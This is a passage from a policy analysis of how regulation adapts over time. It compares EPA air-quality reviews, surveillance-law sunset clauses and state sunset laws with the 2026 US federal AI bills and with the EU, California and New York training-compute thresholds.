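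The EPA has seldom met the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after a lawsuit and a court order. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* found in December 1986 that the agency knew of unanswered scientific questions about all six limits but hadn't systematically matched those questions to its research projects. *NAAQS* (2026), a note from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the reviews as politicized, since stricter limits affect where companies can build and expand.

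The worst figures come from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group that has long criticized the EPA. Its *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence* found that 196 of 200 regulations since 1993 were late, by an average of 2,072 days, or more than five and a half years. The count covers three programs, so it doesn't show how late the air-quality reviews were on their own. The group's later study, *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, examined more than 1,000 deadlines under the Act and found that the agency had missed 84 percent of them.

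Critics disagree about why the EPA misses deadlines. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* blames the agency for never making them a priority. Yeatman (2014) blames Congress for setting too many and providing too little money. He adds that environmental groups end up setting the agency's priorities by choosing which missed deadlines to sue over. Both explanations could be partly right, but Yeatman's matters more to someone drafting an AI law, because a legislature that requires a yearly review without funding it may get late reviews in an order that litigants choose.

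Hurrying a review can also weaken it, because an agency can meet a deadline by doing less of the work that makes the review useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) reports that in 2018 the EPA announced plans to speed up its reviews while disbanding a panel of scientists who had advised it on one of the pollutants.

When a review is late, the old limit stays in force, so delay helps whoever prefers that limit. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, delay let the scheduled cuts go ahead. The air still improved despite the late reviews. Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program cites an EPA estimate that total emissions of the six pollutants fell by 71 percent between 1980 and 2021, while the economy grew by 182 percent. Many other rules and changes in industry contributed to that fall, so we can't infer from it how much the reviews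 achieved.

### Best available technology, for new plants

Another part of the Clean Air Act can keep up with technology without a scheduled review. Since 1977, companies building large new plants in areas that meet the air-quality limits have had to use the "best available control technology." When officials issue a plant's permit, they set an emissions limit based on the greatest reduction the plant can achieve, taking into account energy use, cost and other environmental effects. Once a better filter has worked at one plant, officials can require it at the next without a change in the law.

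Congress applied this requirement to new plants and exempted existing ones until their owners modified them in ways that significantly increased pollution. The exemption seemed fair because fitting new equipment to an old plant is expensive and the owners would presumably replace it before long. But the exemption made an old plant more valuable, since its replacement would need costly controls. Many owners kept their coal plants running for decades. They then fought the EPA in court for years over whether particular overhauls were routine maintenance or modifications that ended the exemption.

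An AI rule that required the best available safeguards would have the same advantage of tightening as safeguards improved. Exempting existing models might do less damage than exempting existing power plants, since developers replace their models much sooner. But a developer could keep updating an exempt model instead of releasing a new one, and regulators would have to decide how much change makes a model new. The standard also depends on somebody having shown that a safeguard works, and companies have a reason to limit what they demonstrate if they expect regulators to require it.

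### Five programs out of thirty-two

American agencies have often promised to reconsider their old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, tried to find out how many did. They started with agency reports responding to a 1992 White House order to eliminate unnecessary rules, asked lawyers and officials for more examples, and added government-wide efforts. This gave them 32 initiatives, 19 from agencies responsible for health, safety or the environment, four from other agencies, and nine from government-wide programs.

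They asked whether each initiative had happened and had led to substantive changes in existing rules. More than half failed this test. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had kept them.

To count as planned adaptation, a program also had to commit in advance to reconsidering the rule from scratch and systematically gather new evidence for that review. Some agencies had changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency had published a series of studies of its rules, but its staff didn't know of anyone using them to change a rule.

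The five programs that qualified were the air-quality reviews, aircraft certification, the monitoring of approved drugs, and the nutrition standards for people and for animals. Five is a generous count, because McCray and colleagues call the drug program a weak form of planned adaptation, and funding cuts had left both nutrition programs without a regular schedule. The sample isn't random, so five out of 32 isn't a reliable estimate of how common such programs are, but the researchers were looking for successes and found few.

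Agencies told the researchers that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. An agency that keeps changing its rules may also look weak, and companies may not comply with a rule they expect it to soften. Neither industry nor public-interest groups pressed for reviews. McCray and colleagues suggest that companies prefer a bad rule they can plan around to one that keeps changing, while public-interest groups fear losing the same fight twice. Planned adaptation therefore came from outside the agencies, usually from Congress.

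All five programs separated the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. The separation is clearest in aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but only the Federal Aviation Administration can rewrite the rules. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after a dispute over faulty cargo doors on the DC-10. By 2010 the board had made more than 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities had carried out over 80 percent of them. The program needs no fixed review date because each accident starts a new inquiry.

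### Which conditions hold for AI

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the ozone treaty's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. But the consensus was incomplete when governments signed in September 1987, as scientists hadn't yet settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments began with a moderate cut and deepened it as the evidence grew stronger. If they had waited for certainty, the treaty's easy adjustment procedure would have been much less useful. Disagreement about the dangers of AI is therefore a reason to make early rules easy to revise, but only a weak reason to have no rules.

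Under the ozone treaty, what governments count is closely linked to the harm they want to prevent, because a kilogram of a given CFC destroys the same amount of ozone whoever makes it. Nobody has found a similarly stable unit for dangerous AI capabilities. Training compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) states that "compute is not harm," although it favors tradable permits for computing power.

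Sources disagree about whether AI has few enough producers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that an international regime could focus on the five to ten biggest companies, and that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counters that AI involves a wider variety of actors than climate policy does, moves faster and offers rivals larger immediate gains. The case that production is concentrated is strong for training the most capable models but weaker afterward, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a factory has to make every kilogram of CFCs.

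The producers of AI also belong to rival states. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, doubts that rivals can trust one another to limit military uses of AI, and thinks rapid progress on global rules may have to wait until the consequences of inaction become too serious. CFCs had little military importance, so the ozone negotiators did not face this problem in the same form. A country could still apply the treaty's method to its own companies, but without the trade bans that discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty.

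Substitutes are harder to judge because they may appear only once a rule is in place. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a post on a personal blog, recounts that the chemical company DuPont spent years calling alternatives to CFCs technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed the treaty. Regulators should therefore be wary when an AI company says that a safeguard can't be built. But replacing CFCs didn't mean giving up what they were used for, since the new chemicals cooled a refrigerator about as well. With an AI model, the ability that customers pay for may itself be the dangerous one. For example, a system that finds flaws in software can help people repair it or attack it. Regulators can realistically hope for safer substitutes for training and security methods, but much less so for the capabilities themselves.

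Independent assessment is the condition governments could most easily create. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who regard shared scientific understanding as a precondition for progress on problems such as climate change. They recommend several complementary reports on AI by different groups, since countries have different priorities. An AI panel would have to report far more often than every four years because the properties of AI systems, unlike those of CFCs, change between reports. It would also need either developers' permission or a law compelling access to test their most capable models, which they can keep on their own computers. The ozone panels didn't need such access because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the open air.

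## Expiry dates: surveillance powers and the 2026 federal AI bills

A law with a sunset clause ends if Congress does nothing, whereas the Clean Air Act stays in force. Supporters of an ordinary American statute can keep it by blocking every attempt to change it, which may take only one committee chair or 41 senators. Renewing an expiring statute requires winning majorities in both chambers and getting the president's signature again.

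When a law expires, the law it replaced usually takes effect again, so people who preferred the earlier law benefit from a lapse. Congress has set expiry dates on the main federal surveillance powers since 2001, and its votes on them show what a deadline can and can't make a legislature do.

### The PATRIOT Act's temporary powers

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act so soon after the September 11 attacks that members had little time to study it. They couldn't yet judge how much power the new threat justified, so they made 16 of the act's surveillance sections expire at the end of 2005 and promised to review them.

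| Enacted | House | Senate | Result | Next expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 357–66 | 98–1 | 16 sections temporary | December 31, 2005 |
| March 2006 | 251–174 | 89–10 | 14 of the 16 made permanent | December 31, 2009 |
| February 2010 | 315–97 | Voice vote | Remaining powers extended unchanged | February 28, 2011 |
| May 2011 | 250–153 | 72–23 | Extended unchanged | June 1, 2015 |
| June 2015 | 338–88 | 67–32 | Extended, with an end to bulk collection of phone records | December 15, 2019 |

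The table leaves out five stopgap extensions of one to three months each. Counting those, six of the nine extensions lasted a year or less, which suggests that Congress often responded to a deadline by setting a new one.

After the 2006 law, three temporary powers remained. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Another, Section 215, allowed secret court orders for business records. The third, from a 2004 law, covered "lone wolf" suspects, foreigners with no proven link to a terrorist group. The Justice Department told Congress in 2009 that it had never used the lone-wolf power. Congress still renewed it in 2010, 2011 and 2015, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an expiry date makes legislators ask whether they still need a law.

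The record of Section 215 is more mixed. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. Few members of Congress understood this when they voted in 2010 and 2011, and the public didn't know until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program in June 2013. At the next deadline, senators who wanted to renew the powers unchanged failed to do so, and the powers lapsed on June 1, 2015. The next day the Senate passed a law that renewed them but ended the bulk collection. The sunset clause was the same as in 2011, but legislators now knew what they were renewing.

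The three powers lapsed again on March 15, 2020. The House had voted 278 to 136 to renew them, and the Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16 in May, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House never took the final vote. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the lapse. For newer cases, the business-records law reverted to its narrower pre-2001 form. A president may be able to end an expiring law just by threatening to veto its renewal, without the repeal by Congress that a permanent law would require.

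### Section 702 and the must-pass bill

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American companies without a warrant for each target. The government also ends up with messages from Americans who write to them. Congress first passed a six-month law in August 2007. It lapsed the following February, and Congress then enacted Section 702.

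| Enacted | House | Senate | Next expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 293–129 | 69–28 | December 31, 2012 |
| December 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | December 31, 2017 |
| January 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | December 31, 2023 |
| December 2023, in the annual defense law | 310–118 | 87–13 | April 19, 2024 |
| April 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | April 20, 2026 |

Congress extended the program each time, but the later renewals were harder fought than the one in 2012. In April 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Without an expiry date, its supporters would probably never have got a vote on it. Both sides could make use of a bill that had to pass, so the 2024 law put new limits on FBI searches but also widened the range of companies that have to help with the surveillance.

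House leaders had proposed a five-year term but cut it to two years to win over Republican holdouts, so Congress faced its next deadline in April 2026. Missing that deadline wouldn't stop the surveillance at once, because a court approves the program for up to a year at a time and each approval stays valid until it runs out.

### Colorado's idea

State governments tried expiry dates on a much larger scale. In 1976 Colorado became the first state to set dates on which its regulatory agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. Common Cause, a citizens' group, promoted the idea, and by the early 1980s about 36 states had passed sunset laws. By 1990 about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs.

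The reviews took a lot of staff time and closed few agencies, most of them small. Many of the agencies reviewed were licensing boards for trades such as barbering. Licensed workers turned up to defend their boards, but customers mostly stayed away, even though they might have paid less without the boards.

Texas kept its system, in which a permanent commission and its professional staff review each agency, usually every twelve years. Texas has abolished dozens of agencies this way and changed many more. Yet in 2017 the legislature adjourned without renewing the state medical board, though nobody in the dispute thought Texas should stop licensing doctors. The lieutenant governor had used the renewal bill as leverage for unrelated measures on property taxes and bathrooms, and the governor had to call a special session.

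### Do temporary laws get a real review?

The law professor Jacob Gersen made the best-known case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that a legislature knows least about a new risk at the start, and that a temporary law lets it act, watch what happens and decide again with better information. He also thought that expiry dates move power from the executive to the legislature, because officials who want to keep an authority have to ask the legislature to renew it. He favored a presumption of temporary laws for newly recognized risks.

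Rebecca Kysar disagreed in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), arguing that each renewal gives lobbyists another chance to win favors and legislators another chance to collect contributions from them. Her main evidence came from tax law, where Congress has repeatedly renewed some breaks with little scrutiny. It extended the research tax credit, first passed in 1981, about sixteen times before making it permanent in 2015. Emily Berman examined security laws in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) and found that the deadlines had mostly failed to produce the reassessment their sponsors promised.

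These findings are more compatible than they first appear. Gersen describes what a legislature could do with new information, and the other two describe what happens when it has no new information or no reason to use it. The phone-records program supports both views, since two renewals changed nothing and the third changed a great deal. An expiry date guarantees an occasion for review, but whether anyone uses it depends on what has come to light by then and on who would suffer from a lapse.

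### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have established in law the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed outside auditors. The draft would also have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them.

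According to the libertarian Cato Institute, nearly all of this would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, including the center, the transparency duties, the audits and the preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, mentions an expiry date only for preemption, though it also lists funding for the center of $100 million a year for only three years, 2027 to 2029.

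The three-year limit on preemption didn't make the draft easier to accept, although an expiry date can have that effect. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state law into a federal ceiling. Another safety group praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but still opposed preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry complained about the auditing and data-sharing duties, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

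### What the FRONTIER Act kept

Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced a narrower, nine-section bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which dropped all of the three-year expiry dates. The only powers in it that lapse are the government's emergency orders.

| Part | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing center | Three years | Left out; a new under secretary of commerce, with no expiry date |
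| Transparency duties | Three years | No expiry date |
| Outside audits | Three years | No expiry date |
| Preemption | Three years, for all state laws specifically on AI development | No expiry date, but only for state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Emergency orders | None | 45 days, or 90 days renewable |

The sponsors thus replaced a broad, temporary preemption with a narrower, permanent one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the main targets. The June draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers summarize their training data. That law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because it isn't mainly about catastrophic risk. States could also keep passing laws to protect children from AI systems.

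The bill gives the under secretary power to change some of its rules instead of making them expire. The under secretary would review the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans every year and could make them stricter. There would also be a review every two years of which models and companies the law covers. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with large revenues and AI spending. The under secretary could only raise these thresholds.

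The bill allows the rules to become stricter, but that restriction means their coverage can only shrink. This conflicts with the bill's instruction to the under secretary, who is supposed to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risks, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, the model could drop out of the law's coverage, and only Congress could bring it back.

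The bill also has a faster mechanism, triggered by events instead of a fixed date. The largest developers would have to hire licensed assessors, who would report at least every six months. If a model's new abilities invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the assessor would have seven days to report the change. The under secretary would have to revoke an assessor's license if technology had made the assessor's methods obsolete. These duties would reveal the kind of information Congress lacked when it renewed Section 215 in 2011.

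The assessors' standard is less reassuring for anyone who wants to preserve a balance, because it doesn't refer to an earlier level of safety. A developer passes if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. If a new model brings ten times the benefits and five times the risk, it passes more easily than the old one did, even though the public is in more danger. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Obernolte's aim of rules that keep "pace without undermining American innovation." That is a reasonable goal, but it differs from equilibrium adjustment, which aims to preserve the earlier balance.

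### Orders that run out

The emergency orders have the strictest expiry dates in the bill. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model based on a preliminary judgment that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

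A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The secretary can't issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

Here the expiry date protects developers from a government that finds it easier to leave a ban in place than to justify it. The sponsors had a recent example to draw on, since the government had improvised controls on AI models in June. The bill would make these orders the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would lapse unless the government proved its case again at least every three months, without the developer having to prove that the model was safe.

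That seems fair for an emergency power aimed at one company, but it could fail in a long emergency. If a model remained dangerous for two years, the secretary would have to make a new finding about eight times, and an official who was busy or friendly to the company could end the protection by missing one deadline.

### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

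A separate bill from Obernolte would now put the testing center into law. The House Science Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment. Congress could therefore enact the center without the duties for developers, or the duties without the center, whereas the June draft would have created them together.

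All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The choice between temporary and permanent rules is therefore still open.

### Who gains from a lapse?

As with the email law, much depends on who can get Congress's attention. An expiry date helps only if the people who need a renewal have enough influence to get one, or if a lapse would do no harm. The parts of the June draft differ considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

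| If this part lapsed | What would return | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing center | An office that the commerce secretary could reshape or close | Developers and officials who want less testing |
| Transparency and audits | No federal duty to disclose or hire auditors | Large developers |
| Preemption | The states' power to regulate AI development | State governments and groups that want stricter rules |

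Letting only preemption expire seems more likely to produce a real negotiation than letting only the transparency and audit duties expire. Developers would have to go to Congress to renew preemption, and the groups that oppose it could demand something in return. Developers also have the money and access to get a hearing. If only the duties expired, developers could wait for that to happen. Their opponents would need a new law to keep the duties, and a president who disliked them could veto it.

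The June draft made federal audits and the preemption of state laws expire together. If they lapsed, developers would be free of the audits but would also lose their protection from state laws. State laws that Congress has preempted normally stay on the books, so California, New York and Illinois could start enforcing theirs again. Each side would have something to lose, which is probably the best reason to keep the expiry dates together. Congress could still renew preemption alone in a hurried stopgap. A clause that kept either from remaining in force without the other would discourage this, although a later Congress could repeal it.

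The FRONTIER Act would remove this bargain. States would permanently lose their power over frontier safety rules, and people who thought the federal rules too weak would need a majority in both chambers to change them. But a hostile president couldn't end the federal rules by letting them expire. Which matters more depends on whether one expects the next few Congresses to strengthen AI rules or abandon them.

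### Three years at the current pace

Three years is shorter than most of the surveillance terms, but AI changes much faster than wiretapping did. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. At that rate, time horizons would double about ten times in three years, growing by a factor of about 1,000.

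METR put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. A thousandfold increase would bring it to about 27,600 hours, or nearly fourteen years of full-time work. This illustrates the pace and isn't a forecast. The trend may slow, METR's tasks are largely about software, and danger doesn't rise in direct proportion to how long a model can work. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate. If horizons doubled only every seven months, as METR estimated in March 2025, they would still grow about 35-fold in three years.

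The same arithmetic applies to the other periods in the two bills.

| Period | What happens | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Provisional emergency order lapses | 1.3 times |
| 90 days | Final emergency order lapses | 1.8 times |
| Six months | Longest gap between outside assessments | 3 times |
| One year | Review of minimum requirements | 10 times |
| Two years | Review of coverage thresholds | 100 times |
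| Three years | June draft expires | 1,000 times |

On these figures, a three-year expiry date can't keep a rule up to date. Congress would write the rule for one kind of system and wouldn't have to reconsider it until systems were far more capable. Critics of preemption have a strong argument here, because the states would be shut out during those three years. To hold the growth between votes to about tenfold, Congress would have to renew the law every year. It already passes a defense policy law every year, and it used that law to extend Section 702 in 2023. But a yearly vote on AI rules would invite stopgap extensions like those Congress repeatedly passed for the PATRIOT Act.

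### Too short for an institution

The Cato Institute objects that three years is too short, because most of the complex oversight system the June draft would create would wind down almost as soon as it was running. It argues that companies and officials would be exposed to "volatile political winds," and that a failed renewal could erase whatever the system had achieved.

The draft's schedule supports this. Audits would begin a year after enactment and take place twice a year, so each developer would have had about four by the time the law expired, and perhaps three when Congress began to debate renewal. An auditing firm would have to hire specialists and win a license for only two years of guaranteed business. The center would compete for the same specialists with AI companies that pay far more, and it couldn't promise recruits that their jobs would last beyond the end of the decade.

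The center would also have a conflict of interest in the renewal. The draft made it responsible for briefing Congress on the dangers that companies reported and for proposing changes to the law's definitions. The early PATRIOT Act renewals lacked such briefings. But the center's existence would depend on the vote, so it would have a reason to describe the dangers as serious and its work as indispensable. That would make it less independent than the assessors in the five programs that McCray and colleagues singled out.

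Defenders of short terms can answer that stability is worth little if the rule is wrong. A permanent law written in 2026 might protect the public from that year's AI systems but leave Congress free to ignore those of 2029. Gersen's argument for temporary laws also applies especially well to AI, since legislators have rarely known so little about what they were regulating. And an institution can outlast the three-year term of the law that created it. Congress has renewed Section 702 repeatedly, and the agencies that use it have had little trouble surviving the deadlines.

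That last comparison is too optimistic, because intelligence agencies have powerful supporters at every renewal and a new testing center may have none. But this objection to expiry dates applies mostly to the center, while the case for them is mostly about preemption. The center needs permanence to recruit experts and build up years of test results. Preemption doesn't, and its expiry would make the best-connected companies return to Congress. A bill could make the center permanent, let preemption and the developers' duties expire together, and allow the center to raise or lower the thresholds in the meantime. Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act does this.

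## Training-compute thresholds in EU and US law

The European Commission can already both raise and lower its AI threshold, a power neither federal bill would give an official. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Laws in California and New York start at 10^26, ten times higher, and leave any change to the legislature. By September 2026 the Commission hadn't changed its threshold, although experts and several governments had urged it to. One difficulty is that good arguments exist both for raising it and for lowering it, depending on which balance the law is meant to keep.

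### Why lawmakers count operations

Before a company pays to train a new model, it needs to know whether the law will apply. It can estimate training compute in advance, but it can't test what the model can do until the model is trained. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists several other advantages of using compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Outsiders can check how much compute was used without seeing a company's secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold rarely affects small companies.

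The simplest way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the length of the training run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would pass the EU threshold in about three days and the US threshold in about 29 days. The company xAI had a cluster of that size by July 2024.

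Another method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Both figures are above the European threshold and below the American one. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, which is accurate enough unless a model is close to a threshold.

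A developer can't stay under a training-compute threshold as easily as Nvidia got under the export limits on chips, because training with less compute usually produces a weaker model. But a developer could report a false figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

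### What each threshold triggers

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | The commerce secretary, until the order's revocation in January 2025 |
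| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports on each new model, and a safety framework from large developers | The legislature, with official advice every year from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, with faster incident reports | The legislature, with official advice every year from 2028 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities," meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, unless its developer can show that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

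President Biden's order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no publicly known model had then reached, to give the government notice of future models. The threshold was much lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also required the commerce secretary to keep the technical conditions up to date, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

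California kept the order's compute threshold and added a revenue test. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for these plans, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but companies must explain what, if anything, they do about the risks.

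New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The act uses California's two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Normally every three months, large developers must also send a new state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, while the maximum European fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be about $300 million.

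### Who may change the number

The AI Act authorizes the Commission to change the European threshold through a measure called a delegated act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. As with an adjustment under the ozone treaty, governments don't have to ratify the change. But unlike the treaty, the Act's revision clause sets no date for a review. It also has no formula for revising the threshold. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary," so the Commission decides when a change is needed.

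California's legislators first planned to let state officials update the rules for AI models, but then kept that power for themselves. *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. A draft of its successor, SB 53, still had a section on the attorney general's authority to update the rules, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). The final law gives nobody that authority. Instead, it requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on whether and how to change the definitions (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

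The department has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders could verify that it applies. It must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. It can recommend changing the metric as well as the number. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Newsom's request after the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had urged lawmakers to allow for both kinds of change.

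The department's first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed no filings as of August 2026. Even if the department recommends a new threshold on time, the legislature still has to pass a bill, and California's laws normally take effect the following January, so a change before 2028 is unlikely.

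New York's process is slower still. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the new office make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. It doesn't mention changing the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds, and an agency implementing a statute can't ordinarily replace a number the legislature wrote into it. The office must publish a yearly report with any recommended updates, but the first isn't due until January 2028.

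### Why the Commission hasn't acted

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers worried about AI risk, also favored a revision. The Commission promised to brief member states that September on its plans.

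The Commission had made little visible progress on the threshold a year later. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

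Slow legislation can't explain the delay, because the EU passed other changes to the AI Act in about six months while the Commission left its power to change the threshold unused. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate package of amendments, mostly to postpone deadlines and fix problems with putting the law into practice. Parliament and the Council adopted it on May 29, 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October. Companies were pressing for the later deadlines, but changing the threshold would have required the Commission to choose between companies that wanted fewer duties and people who feared that a higher threshold would exempt dangerous models.

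A regulator has poor information about how many models a change would affect. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models trained with more than 10^25 operations at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so any count of models above 10^26 is also uncertain. But if a large cluster can perform 10^26 operations in a month, the US threshold no longer covers only future models.

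The range of the forecast matters because somebody has to examine these models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That is more than one person per model at the low end of the forecast, but about 56 models per person at the high end. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would make the workload manageable, but it would also let the regulator's budget determine how much protection the public gets. If 40 models are dangerous, the EU needs to hire more staff instead of raising the threshold.

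### How the measure loses its meaning

Even an accurately reported training-compute figure becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities over time. One reason is that developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they need less compute to reach the same capability. Erben and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as a recent example. If the threshold stays fixed, the strongest model it leaves unregulated therefore becomes more capable every year.

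Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and can give it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York legislators' original bill covered some distilled models. The final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It counts compute from the original training run and the developer's later modifications, but doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model from which a model was distilled. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and distilled it into one that needed only 10^25 FLOP would have duties for the large model but probably not for the small one, even if the small one could do nearly as much harm.

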